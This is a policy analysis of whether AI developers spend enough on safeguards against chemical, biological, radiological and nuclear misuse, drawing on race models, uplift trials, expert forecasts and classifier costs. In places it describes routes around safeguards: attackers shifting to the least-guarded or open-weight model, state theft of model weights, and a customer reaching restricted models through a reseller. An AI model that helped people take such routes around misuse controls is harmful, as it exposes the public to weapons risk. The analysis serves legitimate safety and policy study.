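Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates two reasons for racing. A lab that speeds up improves its odds of leading the market, and it counts only its own share of the danger it adds for all labs. In Gan's illustrative calculation, three racing labs pass through a dangerous period of AI development in 18 months, but would take 69 months under the common rule that is best for them jointly. If full-speed development carries a 75% risk of catastrophe, removing the market contest before the second cause would close more than 90% of the gap in risk between racing and the rule. The contest accounts for 65% of the gap when averaged over both orders in which the two causes could be removed. With a full-speed risk of 25%, that average falls to 44%.

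Those percentages depend partly on Gan's choice to set the strength of competition so that racing labs devote half their computing power to research. The finding about unilateral restraint is more relevant to safeguards. When one lab slows down, its rivals slow down by less, so a pledge to limit speed achieves little unless it binds everyone. Gan studies loss of control over AI, not misuse, and counts only the labs' own losses. Even the common rule might therefore let labs move too fast for society's good, just as two firms that each bore a tenth of the harm would agree to drop their classifiers.

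Firms may also restrain themselves without a rule requiring it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that can advance faster than safety research, but doing so exposes both to a disaster that would end all their profits. They race if the risk is low and hold back if it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can persist, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

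Restraint benefits firms only when the risk of disaster is substantial. In the simplest case of the model, the yearly risk is constant whenever the firms move faster than safety research. If profits would grow by 20% a year in a race and by 10% at the safe pace, two equally matched firms do better by holding back together only when racing brings a disaster risk of more than about 10% a year. An attack using one developer's AI model would also be unlikely to end its rival's profits, and might bring the rival customers. Fear of a shared disaster therefore gives developers less reason to spend on preventing misuse than on preventing loss of control of AI.

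Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival can respond. Armstrong and colleagues find that knowing more about teams' capabilities makes a race more dangerous, but the teams in their model choose a safety level once and cannot react to one another. Developers can switch a classifier on or off at any time, so Fudenberg and Koh's result is the better guide here. Letting outsiders verify that safeguards are running should make cooperation easier.

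Experiments with people give some support to the idea that competition itself encourages risk-taking. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players who were behind in a simulated race chose unsafe development more often, and that players responded to their opponent's earlier choices. In a similar two-company game described in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), the companies each earn 1.0 per round if both are safe and 2.0 if both are unsafe. If only one is unsafe, it earns 2.4 and the other earns 0.6. Unsafe development also moves a company forward 1.5 times as fast. The unsafe choice looks better in every round because its downside comes later, as accumulated risk. Managers judged on quarterly results face a similar incentive, but companies also have lawyers, safety staff and reputations, which volunteers in a game do not.

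### Research that rivals can copy

Every developer that runs a classifier has to pay for the computing time, but the method only has to be invented once. Suppose a better way to recognise dangerous requests costs $100 million to develop and saves each developer that uses it $40 million in damages and lost customers. If five developers use it, they save $200 million in total, so the research is worth doing even before counting the benefit to the public. But if the inventor publishes the method and the others copy it, the inventor recovers only $40 million, so no developer will fund the research alone. The five could each contribute $20 million and come out ahead, but each would rather let the other four pay.

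Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and it is hard to stop anyone from using it. A published method fits this description well. By keeping its method secret, the inventor could stop rivals from using it and might earn back the $100 million by refusing fewer honest requests than they do, but the other four models would go without the improvement. Copying therefore weakens the incentive to invent a safeguard but increases the protection the public gets from each invention.

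Trout expects these spillovers to be large in AI because ideas and algorithms are harder to keep from competitors than physical equipment. Competition can also reduce research by dividing customers among firms, so that each firm gains less from the same discovery. A method that saves one dollar per customer is worth $50 million to a firm with 50 million customers, but only $10 million to each of five firms that divide the same market equally. If the method costs $30 million to develop, the large firm will pay for it, but the five smaller firms will not unless they cooperate.

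Developers may also prefer research that wins customers. Trout points out that a firm which stopped its models from inventing facts would gain a large advantage, while work on preventing rare catastrophes brings no reliable advantage. He cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have a higher priority, which shows that experts see a shortfall but does not measure one. One study of pollution found that firms in more concentrated industries invested more in pollution control, but later work contradicted it.

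### The least protected model

Attackers can choose among models, so the public's protection depends heavily on the least guarded model that is capable enough for their purpose. Economists call this a weakest-link problem. Suppose five developers offer equally capable models, and attackers refused by one developer try the next. Expected harm is $5 billion a year if any model lacks a misuse classifier and zero if all have one. Each classifier costs $200 million. If only four developers run one, they spend $800 million without reducing expected harm, and the fifth could then prevent all $5 billion of it by spending $200 million.

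A developer that wants to protect strangers therefore has little reason to spend if it expects even one rival to refuse to do the same. A developer worried only about its own liability may still spend, since it gains if attackers go to a rival instead. Because attackers can choose the least guarded developer, the case for a common rule is also stronger: getting the last unguarded developer to add safeguards can do more good than all the earlier spending.

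An open-weight model can be a permanent weak link, since its release is irreversible. In practice, however, some attackers give up after a refusal, and others fail because the open model is less capable. If four of the five models have classifiers and the fifth is open-weight, the classifiers cost $800 million, which is worth spending if at least 16% of the refused attackers give up or fail. If 30% do, the classifiers avoid $1.5 billion of expected harm. As open models catch up with closed ones, that percentage is likely to fall, which would reduce the return on the closed models' safeguards.

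Openness has the opposite effect in Gan's model. If every lab published its findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. This openness might reduce the risk of losing control of AI, but it would also give someone building a weapon many more sources of help. Gan notes that real labs are less open than this because they publish late and keep some research private.

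### When competition raises safety spending

Competition can also push companies to spend more on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, October 2026) models one provider that sells access to a language model to several competing businesses. In the paper's example, travel agencies use the model as a customer chatbot. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers or the agency pays a penalty. The provider first decides how much safety training to do, then bargains with each agency over the fee. Each agency then decides how much training to add, and finally the agencies compete for customers.

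Tsoy writes each agency's accident cost per unit of sales as *b*/(*k* + *n*<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>β</sup>, where *n* is the number of safety training examples the provider uses, *k* is the number the agency uses, and *b* is the size of the penalty for unsafe behaviour. The exponent ρ, which is below 1, reflects how well the provider's general training suits the agency's work, and β reflects how quickly accidents fall as training increases. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can expand and take sales from the others. Because its gain comes partly at their expense, the agencies spend more on safety than they would if they acted together to maximise the industry's profit.

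With five agencies, fairly similar services (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and β equal to 1, his formulas give each agency about 1.5 times the safety level that would maximise industry profit. That is still slightly below the level that would be best for the businesses and their customers together. More competition can also lower spending. Going from two agencies to five reduces each agency's target level of safety by about 17%, because each earns less. With many agencies, the provider may offset this reduction, since its training benefits all of them.

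The provider may spend too little on safety because it earns money from safety only through fees and has to split the gains with each agency. Together, the agencies would be willing to pay for more training, but they bargain separately, so none pays for the benefit to the rest. Making the provider liable might not help, because if the law only moves part of an agency's existing liability to the provider, the provider raises its fee and safety spending stays the same. New liability can raise spending if training prevents most of the accidents.

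Tsoy sketches two extensions that make the model more realistic. In the first, several providers compete, which mainly lowers fees and leaves safety spending about the same. In the second, the agencies use an open-weight model, and total safety is generally lower because no provider invests on behalf of all of them.

Tsoy states that he studies lower-impact errors and leaves out catastrophic risks. The omission matters because his mechanism depends on businesses losing money from accidents. A travel agency loses bookings when its chatbot misleads travellers, but it loses nothing when a stranger uses the same underlying model to plan an attack. It therefore has no reason to pay the provider to prevent such attacks. In Tsoy's formula, *b* would be close to zero for this kind of harm, and so would the agencies' spending. He also assumes that more safety training never makes the model less useful,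 but a weapons filter can drive away honest scientists.

The result may still have some bearing on CBRN misuse. Businesses already pay for models that refuse to assist with misconduct, and the staff and tools that developers build for that purpose could make weapons safeguards cheaper. But one of Tsoy's extensions points towards underspending. He adds harm to consumers that no fine covers, and finds that the best level of safety rises if training can prevent most of that harm. The companies' spending does not change, because they do not pay for the harm. Harm to an attacker's victims would have the same effect.

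## Experiments and forecasts: how much harm prevention could avoid

A safeguard avoids harm only if the model would otherwise have helped someone carry out an attack. Most of the controlled evidence on such help concerns biology. AI helped volunteers working at a computer a good deal, but it helped those working at a laboratory bench much less.

### A trial in a working laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial conducted in a laboratory. In the summer of 2025, the non-profit organisation Active Site gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts. Of these, 77 chosen at random could use AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 could use only the internet. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and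 ran without blocking classifiers. Participants were trained in safety and in using language models but not in biology, and had to work out for themselves how to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus. Together, these tasks stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). With so few successes, chance could easily explain the difference. The models seemed to help with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner and was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

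Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% chance that the true ratio lies between 0.74 and 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI slightly reducing the chance of success, having no effect, or more than doubling it. For the three core tasks together, the range was 0.69 to 2.35. Since 6.6% of the internet group completed them, that range would mean a completion rate with AI of 4.6% to 15.5%. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less trust than one planned beforehand.

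The trial was too small to rule out substantial help. Hong and colleagues had assumed when planning it that 18.8% of people would finish without AI and 40.4% with it, but the tasks proved much harder. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial of this size would have detected the effect only about 36% of the time.

The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants did the tasks separately rather than as one continuous project. A real attacker would face more obstacles but might also use AI more skilfully. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication, but no funder had authority over the trial's design.

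One explanation for the low completion rate is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, know-how that people gain only through practice. But lack of practice was not the only obstacle. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Their analysis, for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, also found that models' advice had become more accurate by 2026.

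Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest forms of biological misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak defence. The trial gives this some support, since more than half of the internet group learned to keep human cells alive, a skill that people usually learn from a mentor. Yet more than nine in ten people in each group failed to complete the core tasks, and better advice might not change that. Only a new trial with current models can settle whether it would.

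### Tests at a computer

Models do far better on written questions. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities in early 2025. The Active Site trial tested whether such scores meant that a novice could do the work.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) falls between these two kinds of evidence because it tests people using a model, but only on computer tasks. Novices answered biology questions and solved coding problems, and access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper's claim that they were 4.16 times more accurate appears to rest on an odds ratio, since 17% is only 3.4 times 5%. In one coding task, the average score rose from 0.167 to 0.778. On long-form virology questions, however, the AI group scored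 0.534 and the internet group 0.582, which the paper treats as about the same.

People with some training may gain more from AI than novices do. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that users with basic university biology can ask more precise questions and judge the answers better than novices. It adds that a model can be more capable when software lets it plan and use other tools. A trial of novices with ordinary chatbots could miss both effects.

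In another kind of trial, volunteers write plans for an attack, which experts grade. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) describes an early example, in which RAND gave some of 45 participants a language model as well as the internet. Their plans did not score significantly higher than those of participants who had only the internet. The trial used 2023 models, so it reveals little about current ones.

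Few developers had run such trials by mid-2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) covers seven developers and lists a trial for only one, Anthropic. Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded their work.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a newer trial that compared how much novices were helped by an early version of the company's Beam model and by Kimi K3, an existing open-weight model. Reflection states that the trial was too small for a statistically significant result and that the company has begun laboratory trials for more capable models. Comparing Beam with Kimi K3 makes sense when deciding whether to release Beam, because an attacker could use Kimi K3 anyway. But if every developer compares its model only with the latest rival,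 each release can seem to add little while the help available to attackers keeps growing.

### Anthropic's thresholds

Developers use these tests to judge whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, the level of ability at which their policies call for stronger safeguards. Anthropic applies two such thresholds to chemical and biological weapons in its June 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain a known type of weapon and use it to cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new type of weapon.

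Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1, although it finds this hard to establish with full confidence. It concludes that the model falls short of CB-2, but says this judgement is much less clear than it was for earlier models.

| Test | Who took part | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Virology questions | The model alone | Scored 0.56, against an expert average of 0.221 |
| Protecting a crop from disease | Six biologists, each paired with an AI specialist | Two of three teams without a plant-disease expert beat all three teams with one |
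| Catastrophic biological scenario | Five teams of three | Teams reported moderate to high uplift, but every plan had critical gaps |
| New chemical agent | Seven chemists with the model, three with only the internet | Moderate uplift |

Anthropic considers the crop exercise some of its strongest evidence that the model could replace experts. The graders estimated that the work the teams did within 16 hours would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, but no team did the exercise without AI to test that estimate. With three teams on each side, chance may also explain why the generalists did better. The chemistry trial did include people without the model, but only three. Anthropic also could not test whether the model's biological designs would work. Testers found that the model made over-optimistic plans and sometimes continued with a plan after noticing a flaw in it.

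A model below the CB-2 threshold may still give an attacker substantial help. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's threshold for new weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" an attacker, and now covers those that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 could probably speed up a well-funded team of experts and materially improve its chance of success. Expected harm depends on the size of that improvement, which a finding of above or below the threshold does not measure.

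Anthropic reached the same conclusion about the model's successor, Mythos 5.1, in September 2026. In an outside review, MCNAIR pointed out that this assessment depended on tests that take a lot of human labor. Such tests are hard to repeat at scale, and Mythos 5.1 came less than three months after Mythos 5.

### Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) covers all four kinds of weapon in one trial. Researchers at Amazon and outside specialists tested an unreleased model with 527 people who had at most limited training in the relevant science. One group wrote attack plans using only the internet, another used the model from the start, and a third wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model's help. Experts graded the plans without knowing which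 involved AI.

Gupta and colleagues count uplift as material only if scores rise by a statistically significant amount and by at least a tenth of the scale, both for people starting from scratch and for people revising a plan. Only the radiological plans met this standard. The biological and nuclear plans showed no material uplift. In the chemical plans, the model improved some practical parts of the revised versions but not the science.

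Experts nevertheless rated the model's instruction as expert-level or better in 69% of the chemical plans, 68% of the radiological, 26% of the nuclear and 19% of the biological. Expert-sounding advice alone evidently did not make a novice's plan much better than one written with a search engine. In at least one field, the model had opposite effects on new plans and revised plans, so a trial that measured only one could mislead.

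The radiological result comes from 120 people and one model. The nuclear exercise covered acquiring and moving nuclear material, and its graders did not estimate the chance of mass casualties. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the experts were predicting how they would turn out. The standard for material uplift is also strict enough that smaller improvements could have fallen short of it.

There is a little more evidence on chemical weapons. Anthropic's specialist testers rated Mythos 5's help with them at or near specialist level, higher than its typical help with biological weapons. They also found arithmetic errors, and only trained chemists could follow its instructions for larger-scale production. Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds do not cover radiological or nuclear weapons. The trial by Gupta and colleagues is therefore unusual, but one trial is a weak basis for deciding how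 much a developer should spend on preventing misuse in those fields.

### Tests of safeguards

Gupta and colleagues also tested a remedy. After finding the radiological uplift, Amazon added training data aimed at that weakness and updated its content-filtering system. When the researchers repeated the evaluation, the model no longer exceeded their thresholds. This is direct evidence that a developer can reduce the help a novice gets. But Amazon designed the fix around problems that the same method had revealed, so the result may not hold for an attacker who asks in other ways.

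The models in the Active Site trial had no classifiers, so the trial measured the help that classifiers would have had to block. If that help was as modest as the central estimate suggests, even perfect classifiers could have done little to reduce novices' success in the lab in 2025. They may reduce it more now that models give better advice.

Anthropic restricts access as well as blocking requests. Its *System Card* (2026) describes two versions of its September model. Fable 5.1, for general use, has extra safeguards that stop certain biological tasks, and Mythos 5.1 has a different level of safeguards. Anthropic judged that similar measures on the June model significantly reduced the risk of new weapons compared with a release without them, but it did not measure how much they changed the chance of an attack. Blocking customers' requests would not stop a well-resourced state from reaching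 the unprotected model by other means, such as stealing its weights, and Anthropic thought a determined attempt by such a state could have a significant chance of success.

### From uplift to the risk of an epidemic

Valuing a safeguard requires an estimate of how often extra help would lead to a disaster. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong records. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. In the full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert's estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

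The experts also considered a world in which AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. The median forecast for that case was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if governments required developers to keep the weights of the most advanced models private, developers protected those models against attempts to bypass safeguards, and companies that make DNA had to screen customers and orders. The experts therefore expected these measures together to remove most of the added risk.

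The institute and SecureBio found that o3 matched the top virologists on a test by April 2025, which met the condition for the 1.5% forecast. Most participants had not expected this until after 2030. But a later survey produced a much lower estimate of the risk. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 77 forecasters and experts after Active Site approached the institute in August 2025. The respondents' median estimate for a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage was 0.3%. The two surveys asked different people, but the gap suggests that experts may have treated a high test score as a sign of broader abilities that AI did not yet have.

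Participants in the later survey also predicted the results of the Active Site trial. The median forecast was that 12% of people would finish without AI and 27% with it, but the actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. Virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, at 30% and 40%. AI had done well on a virology test sooner than forecasters expected, but it helped less in the lab than they predicted.

When 65 of the respondents answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They put the risk at 0.7% if a future trial found that AI raised the completion rate from 5% to 25%, and at 1.3% if half of the trial participants succeeded. That last figure is close to the 1.25% from the earlier survey, which is some evidence that the answers are not arbitrary. It also means the high forecasts assume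 AI that helps far more with laboratory work than the models of mid-2025 did.

### The value of avoiding that risk

The forecasts can be used to estimate roughly what prevention is worth. They imply that safeguards reduce the yearly risk from 1.25% to 0.4%. At $10 million per life, an epidemic that killed 100,000 people would do $1 trillion of harm, as much as the disaster in the worked example. The reduction of 0.85 percentage points would therefore avoid $8.5 billion of expected harm each year.

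The more widely quoted 1.5% comes from the virology-test scenario, for which the forecast with safeguards may have been different from 0.4%. Subtracting 0.4% from 1.5% gives 1.1 percentage points and $11 billion a year, but those figures may be wrong for that reason. The table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Expected harm avoided each year |
|---|---|
| None (0.85 points, 100,000 deaths, $10 million a life) | $8.5 billion |
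| Risk falls by 1.1 points | $11 billion |
| Risk falls by 0.4 points | $4 billion |
| One million deaths | $85 billion |
| $2 million a life | $1.7 billion |
| DNA-order screening provides half of the reduction | $4.25 billion from the other measures |

Parry and colleagues' figures imply a fall of 0.4 points if safeguards cancelled the whole effect of a fivefold increase in laboratory success. The number of deaths matters most in the table, and the experts were asked about at least 100,000, far fewer than COVID killed. The calculation also leaves out illness and economic damage. On the other hand, it uses an American value of $10 million per life, and many victims of an epidemic would live in countries whose governments use much lower values.

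Disagreement about the risk makes an even larger difference. In Parry and colleagues' first survey, a quarter of participants put the yearly risk at 0.005% or less and a quarter put it at 1% or more. If the benefit of safeguards were proportional to that risk, the $8.5 billion benefit would fall to about $140 million at the low estimate and rise to $28 billion at the high one. A $1 billion safeguard programme would cost far more than its benefit at the low estimate and far less at the high one.

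Only part of the benefit would come from spending by AI developers. Other companies screen DNA orders, and governments would set any rule against publishing the weights of advanced models. The forecast does not separate the effects of these measures. Parry and colleagues also count accidental releases as human-caused, and safeguards against malicious users would do little about an ordinary laboratory accident.

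The $8.5 billion is also the benefit of a whole package, while the socially optimal level of prevention depends on how much harm the last dollar avoids. Suppose the first $1 billion a year cut the risk from 1.25% to 0.5%, and another $3 billion cut it to 0.4%. The package would cost $4 billion and avoid $8.5 billion of harm, but its last $3 billion would avoid only $1 billion. A government that compared only total cost and total benefit would require too much spending.

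The sum is smaller for the AI of mid-2025. The median risk estimate of 0.2% after the Active Site results covers every human cause, with or without AI. Eliminating all of that risk would be worth $2 billion a year on the same assumptions, and safeguards could eliminate only the part that comes from AI. The larger figures depend on models becoming much more useful to novices, or on models helping trained people in ways that trials of novices do not measure.

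The avoided losses are even smaller for attacks that do not spread. The chemical, biological and radiological scenarios in Gupta and colleagues' trial involved attacks meant to cause 100 or more casualties. If 100 people died, the loss would be $1 billion at $10 million per death, and a safeguard that lowered the yearly risk by one percentage point would avoid $10 million in expected losses a year.

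### Jones's wider question

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Stanford economist Jones (2025) arrives at far larger sums. During COVID, Jones notes, the United States in effect gave up about 4% of its yearly output to deal with a risk of death of roughly 0.3%, and many experts consider the danger from advanced AI over the next decade at least that large. Jones then calculates that if a life is worth $10 million, the figure American policymakers use, avoiding a 1% risk of death would be worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per head. Spread over twenty years, that risk could justify spending 5% of output a year, provided the money reduces it effectively.

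In his full model, Jones varies the size of the danger and how well spending works. In most of the cases he considers, spending at least 1% of output a year is justified, even if the welfare of future generations is given no weight. For the United States, 1% is roughly $300 billion a year. According to Gilson (2026), Jones does not claim to know the exact right amount.

Jones studies existential risk from AI, which includes both the misuse of AI to design a deadlier virus and AI itself wiping out humanity. He asks what society should spend on reducing both dangers, not what developers should spend on safeguards against misuse, so his result cannot establish that developers spend too little on preventing CBRN misuse.

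The scale of the disasters explains most of the gap between Jones's figures and the $8.5 billion. A 1% risk of death for about 340 million Americans over twenty years means 170,000 expected deaths a year, while the forecasters' 0.85 percentage points and 100,000 deaths mean 850 a year. If AI-assisted biological attacks made up a hundredth of the danger in Jones's example, they would account for 1,700 expected deaths a year, twice the forecasters' figure. Whether society should spend billions or hundreds of billions therefore depends heavily on the chance of an epidemic far deadlier than the one in the survey, and no uplift trial measures that chance.

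## What developers have done

No AI developer appears to publish audited figures for what it spends on preventing CBRN misuse. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, divides AI companies' costs into computing for research, other computing, staff and everything else, with no category for safety. For Anthropic, it cannot even separate staff costs from the rest. The available evidence is indirect, such as the computing power safeguards use or the time a company spends on tests. Most of it comes from Anthropic, which discloses more than its rivals, so it is a better guide to that company than to the industry.

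### The cost of running classifiers

The best figures on the drawbacks of safeguards are for misuse classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version of Anthropic's classifiers added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 conversations.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that needs less computing power. A simple check, which reuses calculations the model has already made, screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the company had first improved accuracy by having one classifier read each request together with its answer, but this took 50% more computing power. Using the stronger classifier only on suspicious exchanges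 reduced the computing power needed.

Dario Amodei published the essay *The Adolescence of Technology* on his personal blog in January 2026 (Fortune, 2026). He wrote that for some models the classifiers came close to 5% of the total cost of inference, the computing that answers users.

| Classifiers | Computing cost | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| First version, 2025 | 23.7% extra | 0.38% |
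| Some models in service, January 2026 | Close to 5% of the total | Not given |
| Next version, 2026 | About 1% extra | 0.05% |

These percentages depend on the model's running cost as well as on the classifier. If the same classifier is used on a model that costs five times as much to run, its overhead falls from 23.7% to 4.7%, which is close to Amodei's figure. The 1% is Anthropic's estimate for traffic on Claude Opus 4, one of its more expensive models, so some of the apparent saving may come from the change of model.

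Epoch AI estimates, from press reports of Anthropic's projections, that the company spent $2.7 billion in 2025 on computing to serve customers, out of total expenses of $9.7 billion. Five percent of the $2.7 billion would be $135 million, or 1.4% of all expenses, and 1% would be $27 million. The classifiers probably cost less than $135 million that year, because Anthropic introduced the stricter ones only in May and did not use them on every model. Even $135 million a year would be worth spending if it lowered the yearly risk of a $1 trillion epidemic by about 1 in 7,400.

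Amodei wrote that the classifiers reduced Anthropic's margins, that some rivals had none, and that nothing required companies to keep theirs. He feared a prisoner's dilemma in which companies remove classifiers to save money, and called this a classic negative externalities problem that no single company could solve voluntarily. He is well placed to know what classifiers cost, but his company would also benefit from a rule that imposed the same cost on competitors. He was warning about the future, so his essay is not evidence that rivals have removed their classifiers.

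Safety filters add 1% to inference costs, so a company would save little by removing them. It would gain more by keeping the customers whom a strict filter drives away. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it blocked almost all biology queries and sent them to a less capable model. Anthropic knew that this would frustrate legitimate users, but judged that misuse of the model in biology could be catastrophic. In August it described work to narrow the block. The 1% figure does not include the business lost in the meantime. Anthropic measured the 0.05% refusal rate on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that rate would badly understate the inconvenience to a biologist using Fable 5.

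### Staff, testing time and delays

Outsiders can see when safety staff leave, but not how many a company employs or what they cost. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's research on safeguards and was one of Cunningham's co-authors, resigned in February 2026 with a letter warning that "the world is in peril", according to The State of AI. A resignation may reveal disagreement inside a company, but it doesn't show that the company is spending less on safety, because it can hire a replacement.

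The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Better automation could explain part of such a cut, since a computer can put thousands of questions to a model overnight. But trials with people are much harder to shorten. The Active Site trial gave its volunteers eight weeks in the laboratory, so a company that tests for only a few days cannot run a similar trial on the finished model before releasing it.

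Delays can cost more than staff or computing. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks. The Hindustan Times (2026) reports that Anthropic restored access in early July after reworking the models' safeguards and, by the company's own account, agreeing to work more closely with the American government on tests before release. The newspaper does not link the suspension to any one danger, so it is unclear how much of the lost revenue was a cost of preventing CBRN misuse.

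### Precautions that no law plainly required

Developers have several times added safeguards before anyone could show that a model was dangerous. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of protections than it had used for any earlier model. These included the new classifiers and stronger security against theft of the weights. Jared Kaplan told TIME that the company was not certain the model was risky, but could not rule out that it would help a novice terrorist make a far more destructive weapon. Congress had passed no law requiring these protections. In July 2025, OpenAI rated its ChatGPT agent "High" for biological risk, also as a precaution, and added matching safeguards.

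Anthropic's account bans in 2026 are a third case. The biology section of its September report on misuse describes five investigations that ended in bans. One researcher, in a country where Anthropic does not offer its services, spent weeks planning experiments on bird flu with Claude. Anthropic's classifiers blocked this work on the stronger models, so the researcher had to use two of the weakest, which Anthropic judges gave mostly clerical help. Another customer, who had access through a reseller, got the newer Claude Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application in about an hour, for research on a group of viruses that includes smallpox. Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists intended harm.

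The publication of these cases is some evidence against the strong form of the claim, because a company that cared only about avoiding damages would have a reason not to collect evidence of possible misuse, let alone publish it. Anthropic believes that no private company had previously published evidence that its platform might have been misused for biological weapons.

However, the company had other reasons to act. It was not supposed to serve these users, so banning them lost it little legitimate business. WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026) notes that the company was also about to sell shares, and that it published the report two days after one of its researchers publicly resigned over the dangers of AI. The bans did not always last, and one reseller regained access within days.

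These cases show that some developers will spend money on safeguards without a law forcing them to. That spending could still be too little, because even a firm that expects to bear only part of the harm from misuse will buy the cheapest safeguards.

### Promises, lapses and differences between companies

In 2023 Anthropic promised to define the safeguards for each risk level before its models reached the level below, so it had to define Level 4 by the time it had a Level 3 model. Obsolete found that the company released Claude Opus 4 under Level 3 without fully defining Level 4. Anthropic replied that a revision in October 2024 had replaced the promise, and that its current policy did define the abilities that would call for Level 4. The policy still lacked the detailed warning-sign tests that the original had promised. Writing those tests would have cost little compared with training a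 model, so the episode is weak evidence about spending. It does show that the company could change a commitment before it became inconvenient, although its board must approve changes.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). It would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The models of competition predict this kind of change. The change also weakens Anthropic's earlier argument that its policy gave it a commercial reason to build safeguards in time, because that reason depended on the threat of having to hold a model back.

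The revision may still have been sensible, because pausing would protect few people if rivals released equally dangerous models in the meantime. The new policy also committed Anthropic to regular Risk Reports, one of which showed how unreliable a safeguard can be even after a company has paid for it.

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its contractors' chats had gone without biological classifiers. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access to the affected systems and produced around 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the records that staff would have reviewed. Anthropic later used a model to search the transcripts. The model flagged 1,197 as high risk, nearly all of them from the company's own teams or from deliberate tests. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company raised its rating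 of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low, and said the discovery made other unknown gaps more likely.

This looks more like a mistake than an attempt to save money, since running the classifiers on those chats would have cost little. But finding such mistakes also costs money, and for eleven months Anthropic did not check enough to find this one. The blogger thezvi (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he would have expected mistakes at least as bad, and that the company revealed much that it did not have to. Rivals may have similar gaps they have not found or not disclosed, so the published lapses are a poor basis for ranking companies.

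Independent ratings at least use the same questions for every company. In its July 2025 safety index, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI with a C and Google DeepMind with a C-. Meta and xAI received a D, and the Chinese developers Zhipu AI and DeepSeek received an F. These grades are more than a year old, cover far more than weapons, and depend partly on how much each company publishes. The index's finding that only Anthropic, among the seven companies, had an uplift trial to list is more relevant to whether developers spend too little on preventing misuse. Equally capable models need roughly similar precautions, so large differences between the leading companies suggest that some spend too little or others too much.

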